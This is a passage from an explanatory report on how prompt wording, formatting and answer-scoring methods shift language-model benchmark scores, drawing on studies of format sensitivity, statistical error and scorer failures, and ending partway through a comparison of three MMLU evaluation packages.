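# How prompt choice changes model evaluation scores, and how prompt optimisers compare with simple instructions

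## How a prompt becomes a benchmark score

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers and outside evaluators use benchmarks to measure what models can do. A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions with known answers, and the score is usually the percentage the model answers correctly. The evaluator usually adds other text to each question, such as an instruction or solved examples, and the full input is called the prompt.

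A model's score may change when the text around the questions changes, even if the model and the questions stay the same. This report covers how much scores vary with the prompt, and whether prompt optimisers, programs that search for prompts that raise a score, find anything better than a simple instruction a person could write in a minute. Both questions depend on details of how an evaluation runs, and a single film review can illustrate most of them.

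### The parts of a prompt

IMDB is a collection of film reviews, each with the label "positive" or "negative". Ajith, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *InstructEval*, used it as one of nine tasks on which to compare ways of choosing instructions. Their prompts begin with the instruction, which says what the task is. Demonstrations, that is, solved examples, come next, and the unsolved test question comes last. Every review sits in the same template, a fixed layout with a gap for the text: "Review:" and the review, then "Sentiment:" and the label. For the test question the evaluator leaves the label out. With invented reviews and a single demonstration, the prompt looks like this:

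```
Is this review positive or negative?

Review: I wanted my two hours back.
Sentiment: Negative

Review: A slow start, but the last hour is superb.
Sentiment:
```

A prompt without demonstrations is zero-shot, and one with a few is few-shot; Ajith and colleagues used six, which they drew at random from the task's training examples. The instruction can vary separately. It may name the task, as above. A generic instruction names no task, and a null instruction is no instruction at all. The same review can therefore reach the model in at least six forms:

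| Instruction | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Null | Review: A slow start… Sentiment: | [solved reviews] Review: A slow start… Sentiment: |
| Generic | Complete the following task: Review: A slow start… Sentiment: | Complete the following task: [solved reviews] Review: A slow start… Sentiment: |
| Task-specific | Is this review positive or negative? Review: A slow start… Sentiment: | Is this review positive or negative? [solved reviews] Review: A slow start… Sentiment: |

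Even in the simplest of these prompts, the word "Sentiment" conveys most of the task. But that prompt doesn't limit the answer, so "mixed" or "four stars" would be a sensible continuation. Demonstrations limit the answer by showing the permitted labels. The task-specific instruction may come from a person, another model or a search program.

Evaluators use different templates even for well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four templates that popular evaluation software uses for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult four-option science questions. Two of them ask the model to think step by step and two do not. Two prescribe the exact format of the response's last line. The default temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, ranges from 0 in one package to 1 in another.

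### Reading an answer

A model's response to a prompt depends on the kind of model. A base model has learned only to continue text, so its prompt has to resemble a document that would naturally continue with the answer. An instruction-tuned model is trained further on requests and suitable responses, and tends to treat the same prompt as a request. A reasoning model is trained to write out its working, often at length, before answering.

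Benchmark practice grew up around base models. Evaluators showed the model several examples and then an incomplete phrase, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, recounts, and the film-review prompt still has that shape. With such a prompt there is no need to let the model write anything. The evaluator can attach "Positive" to the end of the prompt and look up how probable the model makes it, do the same with "Negative", and record whichever is more probable. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the calculation as they built it into a widely used software package, the Language Model Evaluation Harness. For a prompt x and an answer y that consists of tokens y₁ to yₖ, the log-probability of the answer is a sum over its tokens:

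log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.30 to "Positive" and 0.12 to "Negative". The evaluator records "Positive", although other continuations share the remaining 0.58 and the model might have produced one of them if it had generated its answer freely.

Scoring answers by their total probability tends to favour shorter ones, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. A three-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a total probability of 0.125 and loses to a one-token answer at 0.2. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens reverses the result, because the comparison is then between 0.5 and 0.2 per token. Biderman and colleagues describe two alternatives. An evaluator can divide the log-probability by the answer's length in bytes, or subtract the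 log-probability that the answer has after a neutral placeholder such as "Answer:", which measures how much the question itself raised it. In a multiple-choice test, the evaluator can also compare either the full text of the options or only their letters.

The other method is to let the model write and then extract an answer from the text. A program usually does this with a regular expression, which is a search pattern. For film reviews, the pattern might pick out the first occurrence of "positive" or "negative", and it would then misread a response that began "This is hardly a negative review". To prevent such errors, some templates prescribe the last line of the response. The score then depends on both getting the answer right and putting it in the required form, and Biderman and colleagues warn that nobody can separate the two without the extraction code and the raw outputs. *Right Answer,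 Wrong Score* (2025) examines how much results differ between ways of reading the answer.

Comparing probabilities suits base models and weak models, which may assign the right option the highest probability without being able to write a tidy response. It does not suit models that must reason first, because the relevant probabilities are those after the reasoning. It is also often impossible, because many companies offer their models only through an interface that does not provide the probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of higher-level mathematics with three options per question, therefore compares length-adjusted probabilities for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and reads generated text for closed ones. This is a reasonable compromise, but it means that a gap between an open and a closed model combines a difference in ability with a difference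 in method.

### The score and its error

Whichever method the evaluator uses, each question ends as a 1 or a 0. Let m be the model, t everything in the prompt apart from the test question, and X the set of test items x₁ to xₙ. If s(m, t, xᵢ) is the mark for question i, the score is the average:

A(m, t, X) = [s(m, t, x₁) + … + s(m, t, xₙ)] / n

Strictly, the rule for reading answers also belongs inside the brackets, but here it stays fixed. A leaderboard lists A next to the model's name, as if A depended only on m.

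Take the dependence on X first. A model that labels 350 of 500 reviews correctly scores 70%, and another 500 reviews from the same source would have given a slightly different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from an endless stock of similar ones. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured score and the score on the whole stock, is then

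√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the proportion correct. For 70% on 500 items this is √(0.7 × 0.3/500) = 0.0205, or about 2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, here from 66% to 74%. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, and many are not. DROP, a reading test, has several questions on each passage, and when Miller accounted for this, the standard error was three times as large. The formula is also unreliable for small benchmarks. With 20 questions, the usual confidence interval can extend above 100%, or have zero width if the model answers every question correctly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends other methods for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. The formula also estimates uncertainty about accuracy across a wider pool of questions than the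 benchmark contains. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, calls this "generalized accuracy" and separates it from accuracy on the fixed benchmark, for which the simple formula overstates the uncertainty.

Two prompts tried on the same questions call for a different calculation. Hard reviews are hard under both prompts, so part of the error cancels in the difference. If the two scores have standard errors SE₁ and SE₂, and the marks have correlation r across questions, the standard error of the difference is

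√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r·SE₁·SE₂)

If each score has a standard error of 2.05 points and the scores are uncorrelated, the difference between them has a standard error of 2.9 points, so a 3-point gap between prompts could easily be chance. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 1.3 points, and the same gap would be hard to attribute to the choice of questions. Studies that report only separate error bars for each prompt omit this correlation.

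None of this covers the dependence on t. The standard error describes what would happen with other questions and the same prompt, and it is silent about another wording. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats prompts as a second thing that the evaluator samples. Leaving out the terms for temperature, model and repeated runs, the variance of an average score over N items and V prompts is

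σ²(items)/N + σ²(prompts)/V + σ²(items × prompts)/(N·V)

where the last term reflects wordings that help on some questions and hurt on others. Most evaluations use one prompt, so V is 1 and the middle term stays at full size however many questions the evaluator adds. Suppose that scores vary across reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 50,000 reviews the error from items falls to 0.2 points, and an evaluator who reports that figure understates the real uncertainty tenfold.

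Messing demonstrates the effect on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' responses. Intervals that rested on one prompt and one grading model, and that should have contained the target value 95% of the time, did so only 78% of the time at 2,000 comparisons; at 100 comparisons they had been roughly adequate. More data had narrowed the interval around the result of one arbitrary set-up. (Since the grading model varied too, wording is not the only cause.)

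The prompt's share of the variance in scores depends partly on which wordings count as the same task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Messing's four wordings gave scores between 83.9% and 85.3%. He had excluded a fifth wording that didn't tell the model to answer with a letter and so produced many cut-off responses. Including it and counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt's share from 2.7% to 70%.

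Scores also vary between repeated runs, because a model that samples its tokens may answer the same prompt differently each time. *Brittlebench* (2026) divides the variance of scores into item difficulty, prompt sensitivity and run-to-run variation. But it has only one run per question and wording, so its estimate of prompt sensitivity includes run-to-run variation and is an upper bound. Epoch AI also had trouble separating the two when it tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond. Scores ranged from 74% to 80% across prompts and temperatures, but repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much.

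### Choosing a prompt and testing it

An evaluator who tries ten prompts and reports the best one also biases the score upward. Even if all ten are equally good, one will score highest by chance, and its score will overstate what it can do. Messing gives the expected excess for a similar case, in which a developer submits K model variants to a leaderboard, as the standard deviation of the noise times the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. For ten prompts that maximum is about 1.54, so if the noise is independent and has a standard deviation of 2.05 points, the best prompt would look about 3 points better than it is. Prompts tried on the same questions share part of their noise, which reduces the excess to about 2 points if the correlation is 0.5. The excess still grows with every further candidate, and a prompt optimiser may try hundreds.

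The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of examples, the validation set, and measure it on another, the test set. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, calls failure to do this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in getting a model to show what it can do. It recommends splitting the items into three sets that don't overlap: two to five items for trying things out by hand, 70–80% for tuning the prompt, and 20–30% for the final measurement, which nobody looks at until the tuning is over. These percentages are a rule of thumb, and the tuning share can be much smaller for a very large benchmark.

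The split makes the final score on a small benchmark less precise. It would leave about 40 to 60 GPQA-Diamond questions for the final measurement. At an accuracy near 77%, the standard error would rise from 3 points to between 5 and 7, enough to hide the gain from a moderately better prompt.

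## How far scores move when wording or format changes

Researchers measure prompt sensitivity by running the same questions under several prompts and comparing the scores. They usually report the spread, which is the highest accuracy minus the lowest. Trying more prompts can widen the spread but can't narrow it. If accuracy under different prompts follows a normal distribution, ten prompts will span about three standard deviations on average, and 320 prompts nearly six. Two studies of the same model can therefore report very different spreads just because they tried different numbers of prompts.

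### Punctuation, spacing and capital letters

An often quoted spread of 76 points comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), by Sclar, Choi and colleagues. They took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks with written instructions. They kept each task's demonstrations fixed, varying only the punctuation after field names such as "Passage", the spaces or line breaks between fields, the capitalisation, and the numbering of answer options. They generated the formats from a hand-written grammar, so that each was one a person might plausibly have chosen. They tested Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon-7B with and without instruction tuning, and GPT-3.5.

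With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points across models and numbers of demonstrations. The largest spread for Llama-2-13B was 76 points, and a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every Llama 2 setting. Some of this is noise from the choice of questions. With 1,000 examples per task, accuracy near 60% and a correlation of 0.8 between formats, ten equally good formats would still spread over about 2 points. Differences between formats therefore account for most of the typical spread and nearly all of the largest spreads.

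The largest effects can come from tiny edits. One task asks the model to sort short passages by whether the stereotype they contain concerns gender, profession, race or religion. Accuracy was 4.3% with a colon after the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without the colons. Guessing among four labels would score about 25%, so the format with colons must have pushed the answers towards wrong labels, as would happen if the model chose one rare label almost every time. On another task, changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%. Most single edits do much less. Sclar and colleagues found that 11% of single edits moved accuracy by 5 points or more when they scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the permitted labels, and 24% did when they matched the start of the model's generated text.

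They also ran a wider search with 320 formats per task. Testing every format on every example would have taken too many model runs, so their program, FormatSpread, ran most of its tests on formats that seemed likely to score best or worst. Llama-2-70B with one demonstration had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2. Llama's figures are based on label probabilities and GPT-3.5's on generated text. Matching generated text generally gave larger spreads in this study, so the difference in method probably makes GPT-3.5 look more sensitive to format than it was.

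No format was good for every model. When either Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points under one format, it trailed by at least 2 points under another format 14% of the time. In about three quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. Sclar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the range of scores across plausible formats.

One study's results suggest that programs will struggle to find better prompt formats by making small edits. The study tested chains of three formats, each one edit away from the last, to see whether accuracy rose or fell steadily along the chain. It did so in about a third of cases, the rate expected if the three accuracies were in random order. An edit that improves accuracy therefore doesn't indicate whether the next one will.

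### The worst phrasing of each query

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, reworded whole requests like those users send to a chatbot. For each request in a small benchmark, GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases, which people checked and corrected. Seven models answered the original request and all ten paraphrases. A GPT-4 Turbo model compared each response with one of its own, and the score is the estimated chance that the tested model's response wins.

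For Llama-2-70B-chat the average over all versions was 29.2%. Taking the best version of every request gives 54.9%, and taking the worst gives 9.4%, hence the study's headline gap of 45.5 points. But the best version differs from one request to the next, and no single way of writing prompts produced either figure. The gap is between an evaluator with perfect luck on every request and one with perfectly bad luck. It also depends heavily on the number of versions. Cao and colleagues calculated the average gap for smaller sets:

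| Versions of each request | Best minus worst, Llama-2-70B-chat |
|---|---|
| 2 | 16.3 points |
| 3 | 24.5 points |
| 6 | 36.6 points |
| 11 | 45.5 points |

The standard deviation between versions of one request was 15.6 points, but an ordinary benchmark score averages over many requests. If a benchmark had 100 such requests and the evaluator picked a version of each at random, the errors would largely cancel, and the average would typically vary by about 15.6/√100, or 1.6 points. Sclar's format effects don't cancel in this way, because one format applies to every question in the run and can shift all their scores in the same direction.

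The gap matters more to a user who sends one request and gets one response. But wording may not explain all of it, because eleven responses sampled from a single version would also differ in score.

Cao and colleagues then tried to predict the bad versions and mostly failed. The three Llama models had the same worst version in only 2% of cases. Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, correlated with performance about as often positively as negatively. When asked which of two versions would lead to a better response, the models did little better than chance. Letting a model rewrite the request in its own way lowered scores, by an average of 13.5 points for Llama-2-70B-chat. Combining the model's token probabilities across all eleven versions worked better. The 70B model scored 31.4%, slightly above its average, although the 13B model lost 6.7 points.

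### Many variants at once

Both studies changed one aspect of the prompt. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) changed five together: the instruction's wording (13 versions), the labels of the answer options (6), the separator between options (7), the order of the options (6), and the number of demonstrations (none or five). The combinations give 6,552 prompts per question. The study used them to test five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of 78 multiple-choice datasets, which yielded about 250 million predictions.

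On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a short text, the OLMo model's accuracy ranged from 1% to 99% across prompts. One of the six answer orders always places the correct option first. A model that tends to choose the first option will score very high with that order, whether or not it understands the text, and very low with an order that always puts the correct option elsewhere. The extremes may therefore reflect a tendency to choose a particular position, combined with a search over thousands of prompts.

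Averaging over the other four aspects gives a smaller gap of 8 points between Mistral-7B's best and worst instruction wordings. This is close to the median spread that Sclar and colleagues found for formats, though the models, tasks and type of change were all different. Demonstrations consistently narrowed the range of scores, but it still exceeded 20 points on the datasets that Habba and colleagues plotted. Some questions were unaffected, with the model getting them right, or wrong, under every prompt.

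In the same data, when trials were limited, choosing the best value for each aspect of the prompt separately, such as the separator, worked better than copying the best complete prompt seen so far. Copying became reliable only after tens of millions of observations. The average score for a separator draws on every sampled prompt that contains it, whereas the top prompt in a small sample ranks first largely because of luck.

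### Remedies for format sensitivity

Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, tested ways to make scores less sensitive to prompt format. They ran eight open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters each, on 52 tasks from the collection Sclar used. Each task had 1,000 examples and ten formats, and each prompt included two fixed demonstrations.

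The most successful remedy, batch calibration, needs no training. A format may make one label, say "Positive", more probable for every review. To remove this bias, the evaluator computes each label's average log-probability over a batch of questions and subtracts it from that label's log-probability on each question. This raised average accuracy on all eight models and significantly narrowed the spread on six. However, the method assumes that the labels are about equally common. If 90% of the reviews are positive, the subtraction also removes some of the model's correct preference for "Positive". In a test with that imbalance, the method ranked below the plain two-demonstration prompt.

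Averaging the label probabilities over several formats narrowed the spread of scores on four models but lowered accuracy, because one bad format could drag down the average. Fine-tuning the models on examples in many formats clearly raised accuracy, but it narrowed the spread on only one model of eight and widened it on another.

How the researchers read the models' answers mattered as much as any remedy. When they compared label probabilities, Gemma 2 9B had a median accuracy of 66% across formats, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. When they let the model write its answer and required an exact match, median accuracy fell to 55% and the standard deviation rose to about 16 points. All eight models varied more with written answers, though the difference for Llama 3.1 8B was only between 3 and 5.5 points. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that prompt sensitivity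 may be more a product of evaluation methods than a flaw in the models, and results like these support that view.

### Synonyms and sentence structure

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the benchmark questions themselves, which only Cao's experiment did among those covered so far. A Llama model produced two new versions of each of three benchmarks, one that replaced words with synonyms and one that kept the words but changed the sentence structure, for instance from active to passive. The benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice general knowledge), SQuAD (finding an answer in a Wikipedia passage) and AMEGA (open clinical questions, which an automatic grader scores out of 50). 23 models, with about 0.3 to 235 billion parameters where the size is public, answered the original and both new versions without demonstrations.

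| Benchmark | Average loss with synonyms | Average loss with new structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy | 7.72 points | 1.64 points |
| SQuAD, word overlap with the answer (F1) | 3.38 points | 2.72 points |
| AMEGA, out of 50 | 1.25 points | 0.54 points |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface words than on an abstract grasp of language. The MMLU result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because some of the synonym substitutions replaced technical terms. In one of their examples, a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct answer "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong option "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". A psychology student would also find the new question harder. The rewriting model was told to preserve such terms but evidently did not always do so. Some of the 7.72 points therefore comes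 from damage to the questions. On SQuAD, where the answer had to stay word for word in the passage, the gap between the effects of synonym changes and structural changes is much smaller.

Rankings tended to change less where scores fell more. The researchers compared the order of the 23 models before and after rewording using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when every pair of models keeps its order. On MMLU, synonyms lowered scores by nearly 8 points, but τ was 0.98, meaning that only two or three of the 253 pairs switched order. On SQuAD and AMEGA, τ fell to 0.87 for the new sentence structure, or about 16 pairs. GPT-OSS-120b, for example, rose from 14th to 9th on SQuAD. Models keep their order if they all lose the same amount, but even small losses can reorder models with similar scores if the losses are uneven. Chance may also have contributed, because the SQuAD sample had 1,000 questions and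 AMEGA has 135, compared with almost 16,000 for MMLU.

### Eight models that hardly moved

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) contrasts with these findings. Ku gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from past papers of the Law School Admission Test. Each question has five options and tests either logical reasoning or reading comprehension. Ku used three prompts, the first of which was minimal and simply introduced the question and asked for the answer. The second told the model that it was an instructor with a perfect score and gave it a method for eliminating wrong options. The third told the model to reply with only a single letter.

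| Model | Minimal | Structured | Letter only | Equivalence tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 9 of 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 8 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.9% | 8 of 9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.0% | 5 of 9 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% | 4 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% | 0 of 9 |
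| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% | 0 of 9 |

No model showed a significant overall difference between the prompts. A non-significant result can mean that the effect is tiny or that the measurement is too imprecise to detect it, so Ku added equivalence tests. A model passes these only if the data show that its scores under two prompts differ by less than 2 points.

Much of this stability in the strongest models is due to their scores already being close to the maximum. GPT-5 missed about 12 of the 1,037 questions under the minimal prompt, so a better prompt could have added at most 1.2 points. A poor prompt could still have hurt performance. None of these did, but the questions were so easy for GPT-5 that a slightly worse prompt might not have affected its score.

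The two small models' scores moved by only 1.3 and 1.5 points, and a ceiling cannot be the reason, because both models had ample room to score higher or lower. However, they failed every equivalence test, which shows that the measurements were imprecise. If a change of prompt alters the mark on 25–30% of questions, as it did for these models when Ku shuffled the answer options, the standard error of the difference between two prompts is about √(0.3/1,037), or 1.7 points. A real effect of 3 or 4 points could then go unnoticed. The result rules out anything like the 15-point spreads on Sclar's more sensitive tasks but is compatible with the smaller effects found elsewhere.

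The design also differs from the earlier studies in ways that tend to make scores look more stable. It used three prompts, and scores across three prompts span about half the range they would across ten. Only the instructions varied, while the layout of the questions and options stayed the same. All eight models write out their reasoning before they answer, even when the prompt asks for a single letter. Switching that reasoning off lowered GPT-5's score by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4's by 2.5, a larger drop than any change of prompt caused in either model.

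A large spread between prompts on a small test may not hold on a larger one. In the same study, the 8B model scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% under the three prompts on a newer paper with 77 questions. That 17-point spread is statistically significant and looks like severe prompt sensitivity, but on the 1,037 questions the spread was only 1.5 points and the prompts ranked in a different order.

### Model size and family

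Early studies give mixed evidence on whether larger models' scores are steadier. Sclar and colleagues found large spreads at every size of Llama 2. In Cao's data, the standard deviation between versions of a request was 13.3 points for the 7B Llama model, 16.3 for the 13B and 15.6 for the 70B. But the smaller models won less often, and a score close to zero has less room to vary. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024) suggests that larger models are steadier. After the researchers shuffled the answer options, the Llama 3 models lost the least accuracy, especially the 70B version, while smaller models such as Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B generally lost more.

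The clearest evidence in favour of large models comes from Seleznyov and colleagues, who ran two of them on ten of their tasks:

| Model | Accuracy | Average spread over formats |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 16.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5% | 19.0 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 points |

GPT-4.1 was barely more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, yet its spread was a sixth as large. Neither model scored near 100%, so GPT-4.1's small spread, unlike GPT-5's on the LSAT, is not a ceiling effect. The large models still had spreads of 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Taking a majority vote over several formats reduced the average spread to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for DeepSeek V3 without lowering accuracy, but it required several runs per question. The researchers attribute the large models' smaller spreads to scale, but these models were also trained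 differently from the small ones, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

Kostić and colleagues report the opposite for MMLU, where larger models lost more accuracy when words were replaced with synonyms (a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of model size). Their figures for individual models suggest that this is because the smallest models scored too low on the original questions to fall much further. Llama-3.2-1B began at 25.7%, about what guessing among four options would score, and lost 0.9 points. Among the models that began above 60%, losses ranged from 7.6 to 10.2 points with no obvious relation to size. Qwen3's 4B model lost 9.7 points and its 235B model lost 9.4. On SQuAD and AMEGA, where guessing scores close to zero, larger models tended to lose less.

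Models of similar size can also differ greatly in how much prompt changes affect them. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) compares models by flip rate, the share of questions on which a model's answer changes. Under the more damaging of two kinds of prompt change, Llama 3.1 8B had flip rates of 5–11% on three health tasks and lost 2.4 points of accuracy on average, while Mistral-7B had flip rates of 15–38% and lost 12.4 points. Models with similar flip rates can lose different amounts of accuracy, because a change from one wrong answer to another leaves accuracy unchanged and a change from wrong to right raises it. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both changed about 19.5% of their answers, but Qwen2.5-7B lost 6 points and GPT-4.1-Nano lost 8.

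### Individual answers behind a stable average

Accuracy can stay almost the same even when many answers change between right and wrong. When Ku shuffled the answer options, the 7B model's accuracy went from 56.7% to 57.5%, but 150 questions went from right to wrong and 158 from wrong to right, together 30% of the test. Shuffling was probably not the main cause, because in five runs with the same prompt, the model gave the same answer every time on only 35% of the questions.

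Separating the effect of a prompt from this ordinary variation takes many runs per question. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) ran each question 20 times on its own and 20 times with meaningless text in front of it, which consisted of about 10,000 tokens of invented words, in ten versions. They tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks, with reasoning switched off or set as low as possible.

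For question i, let Δᵢ be the share of correct runs with the extra text minus the share without it. The average of Δᵢ over N questions is the ordinary change in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also average the size of the change, ignoring its direction:

instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N

If one question in ten falls from 90% correct to 40% and another rises from 40% to 90%, accuracy doesn't change at all, but instability is 10%. A further measure, worst-tail degradation, is the average fall among the tenth of questions that suffer most. Both measures would be above zero even if the extra text did nothing, because 20 runs give only a rough estimate for each question. The researchers estimated this excess by resampling the runs without extra text, and subtracted it. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, these were some of the results:

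| Model | Change in accuracy | Instability | Average fall in the worst-hit tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 points | 2.4% | 10.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 points | 4.6% | 26.2 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 points | 4.3% | 19.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 points | 4.8% | 15.9 points |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −3.6 points | 8.3% | 47.3 points |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy was the same with and without the nonsense in the prompt, but its chance of answering correctly fell by about 20 percentage points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. Across all models and benchmarks, instability was as high as 13.6%, and the drop on the worst-affected tenth was as large as 53.2 points. GPT-5.4's new errors on MMLU-Pro were mostly calculation mistakes.

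Fragile questions differ from model to model, so an evaluator can't solve the problem by removing them from the benchmark. The correlation between two models' changes on MMLU-Pro averaged 0.00. A model's results tended to change more on questions where it had already been uncertain, but the uncertainty did not predict the direction of the change.

The experiment adds text without rewording the question, so its figures don't estimate the effect of paraphrasing it. Even ten tokens of invented words produced measurable instability in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

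Reasoning reduces the effect. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to think step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3% to 1.3%, and even a low level of reasoning brought GPT-5.4 close to GPT-5.5. This fits the stability of the reasoning models on the LSAT. Some questions were still badly affected at the highest reasoning setting. The training that turns a base model into an assistant seems to increase the effect. After this training, the MMLU score of Google's gemma-4-12B rose from 58.5% to 78.5%, but the average fall in its worst-hit tenth grew from 24.5 to 40.7 points.

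Similar evidence on rewording comes from one clinical task. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) tested many candidate prompts on Llama 3 70B, paraphrasing each in three ways and counting the answers that changed. Prompts with nearly the same accuracy differed widely in how often their answers changed, and some of the most accurate prompts were among the unstable ones. A prompt optimiser that selects only for accuracy therefore cannot distinguish a stable prompt from an equally accurate unstable one.

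## Why the same question gets different scores

The model first turns the prompt into a response, or into probabilities for the permitted answers. A scorer (the rule or program that assigns scores) then compares the result with the answer key. Rewording the prompt can change the score at either step, because the model may give a different answer, or it may give the same answer in a form that the scorer scores differently.

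On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about novels and film scripts, wording the same answer differently can lower a model's score. Suppose the reference answer is "50 years", and the model writes "50 years" under one template and "Fifty years" under another, an example pair from Hua and colleagues. This benchmark is usually scored with F1, which combines the share of the response's words that occur in the reference with the share of the reference's words that occur in the response. "50 years" scores 1. "Fifty years" has only "years" in common with the reference, so both shares are 1/2 and F1 is 0.5. If the model wrote "It took fifty years" under a third template, the shares would be 1/4 and 1/2, and F1 would be 0.33.

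In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the answer itself changes. They asked a model which of four animals does not lay eggs: chickens, dogs, frogs or turtles. The model chose dogs when the template's heading was "Answers" and chickens when it was "ANSWERS". The second answer is wrong, so even a more flexible scorer would not mark it correct.

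### How a scorer misses a correct answer

Probability scoring fails when the model would not begin its response with any of the answers the evaluator compares. In multiple-choice tests, evaluators often look only at the first token after the prompt and record whichever option letter is most probable there. Suppose a chat model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90 at that point, "C" 0.05 and "A" 0.03. The evaluator records C. But once the model has written "Sure, the answer is", it may give "A" a probability of 0.8, so its written answer would usually be A.

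*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a model's first-token choice differs from its written answer, using a trained classifier to read the written answers. On MMLU, the two differed on 51.4% of questions for Llama-2-7B-chat, whose accuracy was 41.0% by written answer and 34.9% by first token. The second version of Mistral-7B mostly began its answers with a letter. Its first-token choice and written answer differed on 10.2% of questions, and scoring by first token lowered its accuracy by only 0.4 points. *Look at the Text* (2024) also reports generally higher MMLU scores from written answers.

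The prompt can shift the first-token choice much more than the written answer. Wang and colleagues used survey questions with shuffled options. When the prompt included an example of the answer format ending in "Answer: C", Llama-2-70B-chat's first-token choice was "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt asked it to start with a single letter. Its written answers to the prompt with the example were more evenly spread across the options.

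A program that marks answers by text matching must first find the answer and then compare it with the reference, and it can fail at either step. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) measured these failures separately in 36 open models on 15 benchmarks. The prompt told each model to end with "Final answer:" and its answer. The study compared the program's marks with those of a large language model, which agreed with people on 97.5% of a checked sample. On open-form mathematics, the program scored Llama-3 70B too low by 30.4 points, 29.0 of them because it couldn't find the answer. On questions about a passage, Gemma-3 27B almost always used the required form but lost 28.7 points at the comparison step, where wordy answers often failed to match the reference. On multiple-choice tests, text matching moved Qwen-3 32B down nearly 18 places among the 36 models. The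 study used one form of prompt, so it doesn't measure prompt sensitivity directly, but it shows how many points depend on a model's phrasing, which a new template can easily change.

### Three versions of MMLU

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, noticed that LLaMA 65B scored far lower on MMLU than its developers had reported. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to evaluation software. Three packages used the same questions with five demonstrations each, but they scored the answers differently:

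- The original MMLU code compared the probabilities of the four option letters.
- HELM, a package from Stanford, let the model produce its next token and required the correct letter.
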